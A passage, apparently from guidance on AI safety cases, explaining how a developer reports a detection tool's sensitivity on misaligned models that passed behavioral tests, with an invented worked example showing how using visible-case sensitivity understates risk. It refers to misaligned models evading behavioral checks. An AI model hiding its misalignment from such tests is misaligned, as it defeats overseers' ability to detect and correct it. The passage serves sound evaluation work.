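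- **Its sensitivity on cases that behavior missed.** The team should give the number of such cases, explain how it knew the correct answers, and say how many of them the tool flagged. If it has no such cases, it should describe this sensitivity as unknown and not substitute the figure for visible cases.

In the invented example, suppose the developer found 12 misaligned models that had passed the behavioral tests, and the tool flagged 4 of them. Its estimated sensitivity on such models would be 33 percent, and a clean reading would lower the risk from 3.2 to 2.3 percent. With only 12 cases, a 95 percent interval for the sensitivity runs from about 10 to 65 percent, so the risk after a clean reading could be from about 1.2 to 3.1 percent. A developer who used the 90 percent sensitivity measured on visible cases would have reported a risk of 0.35 percent.
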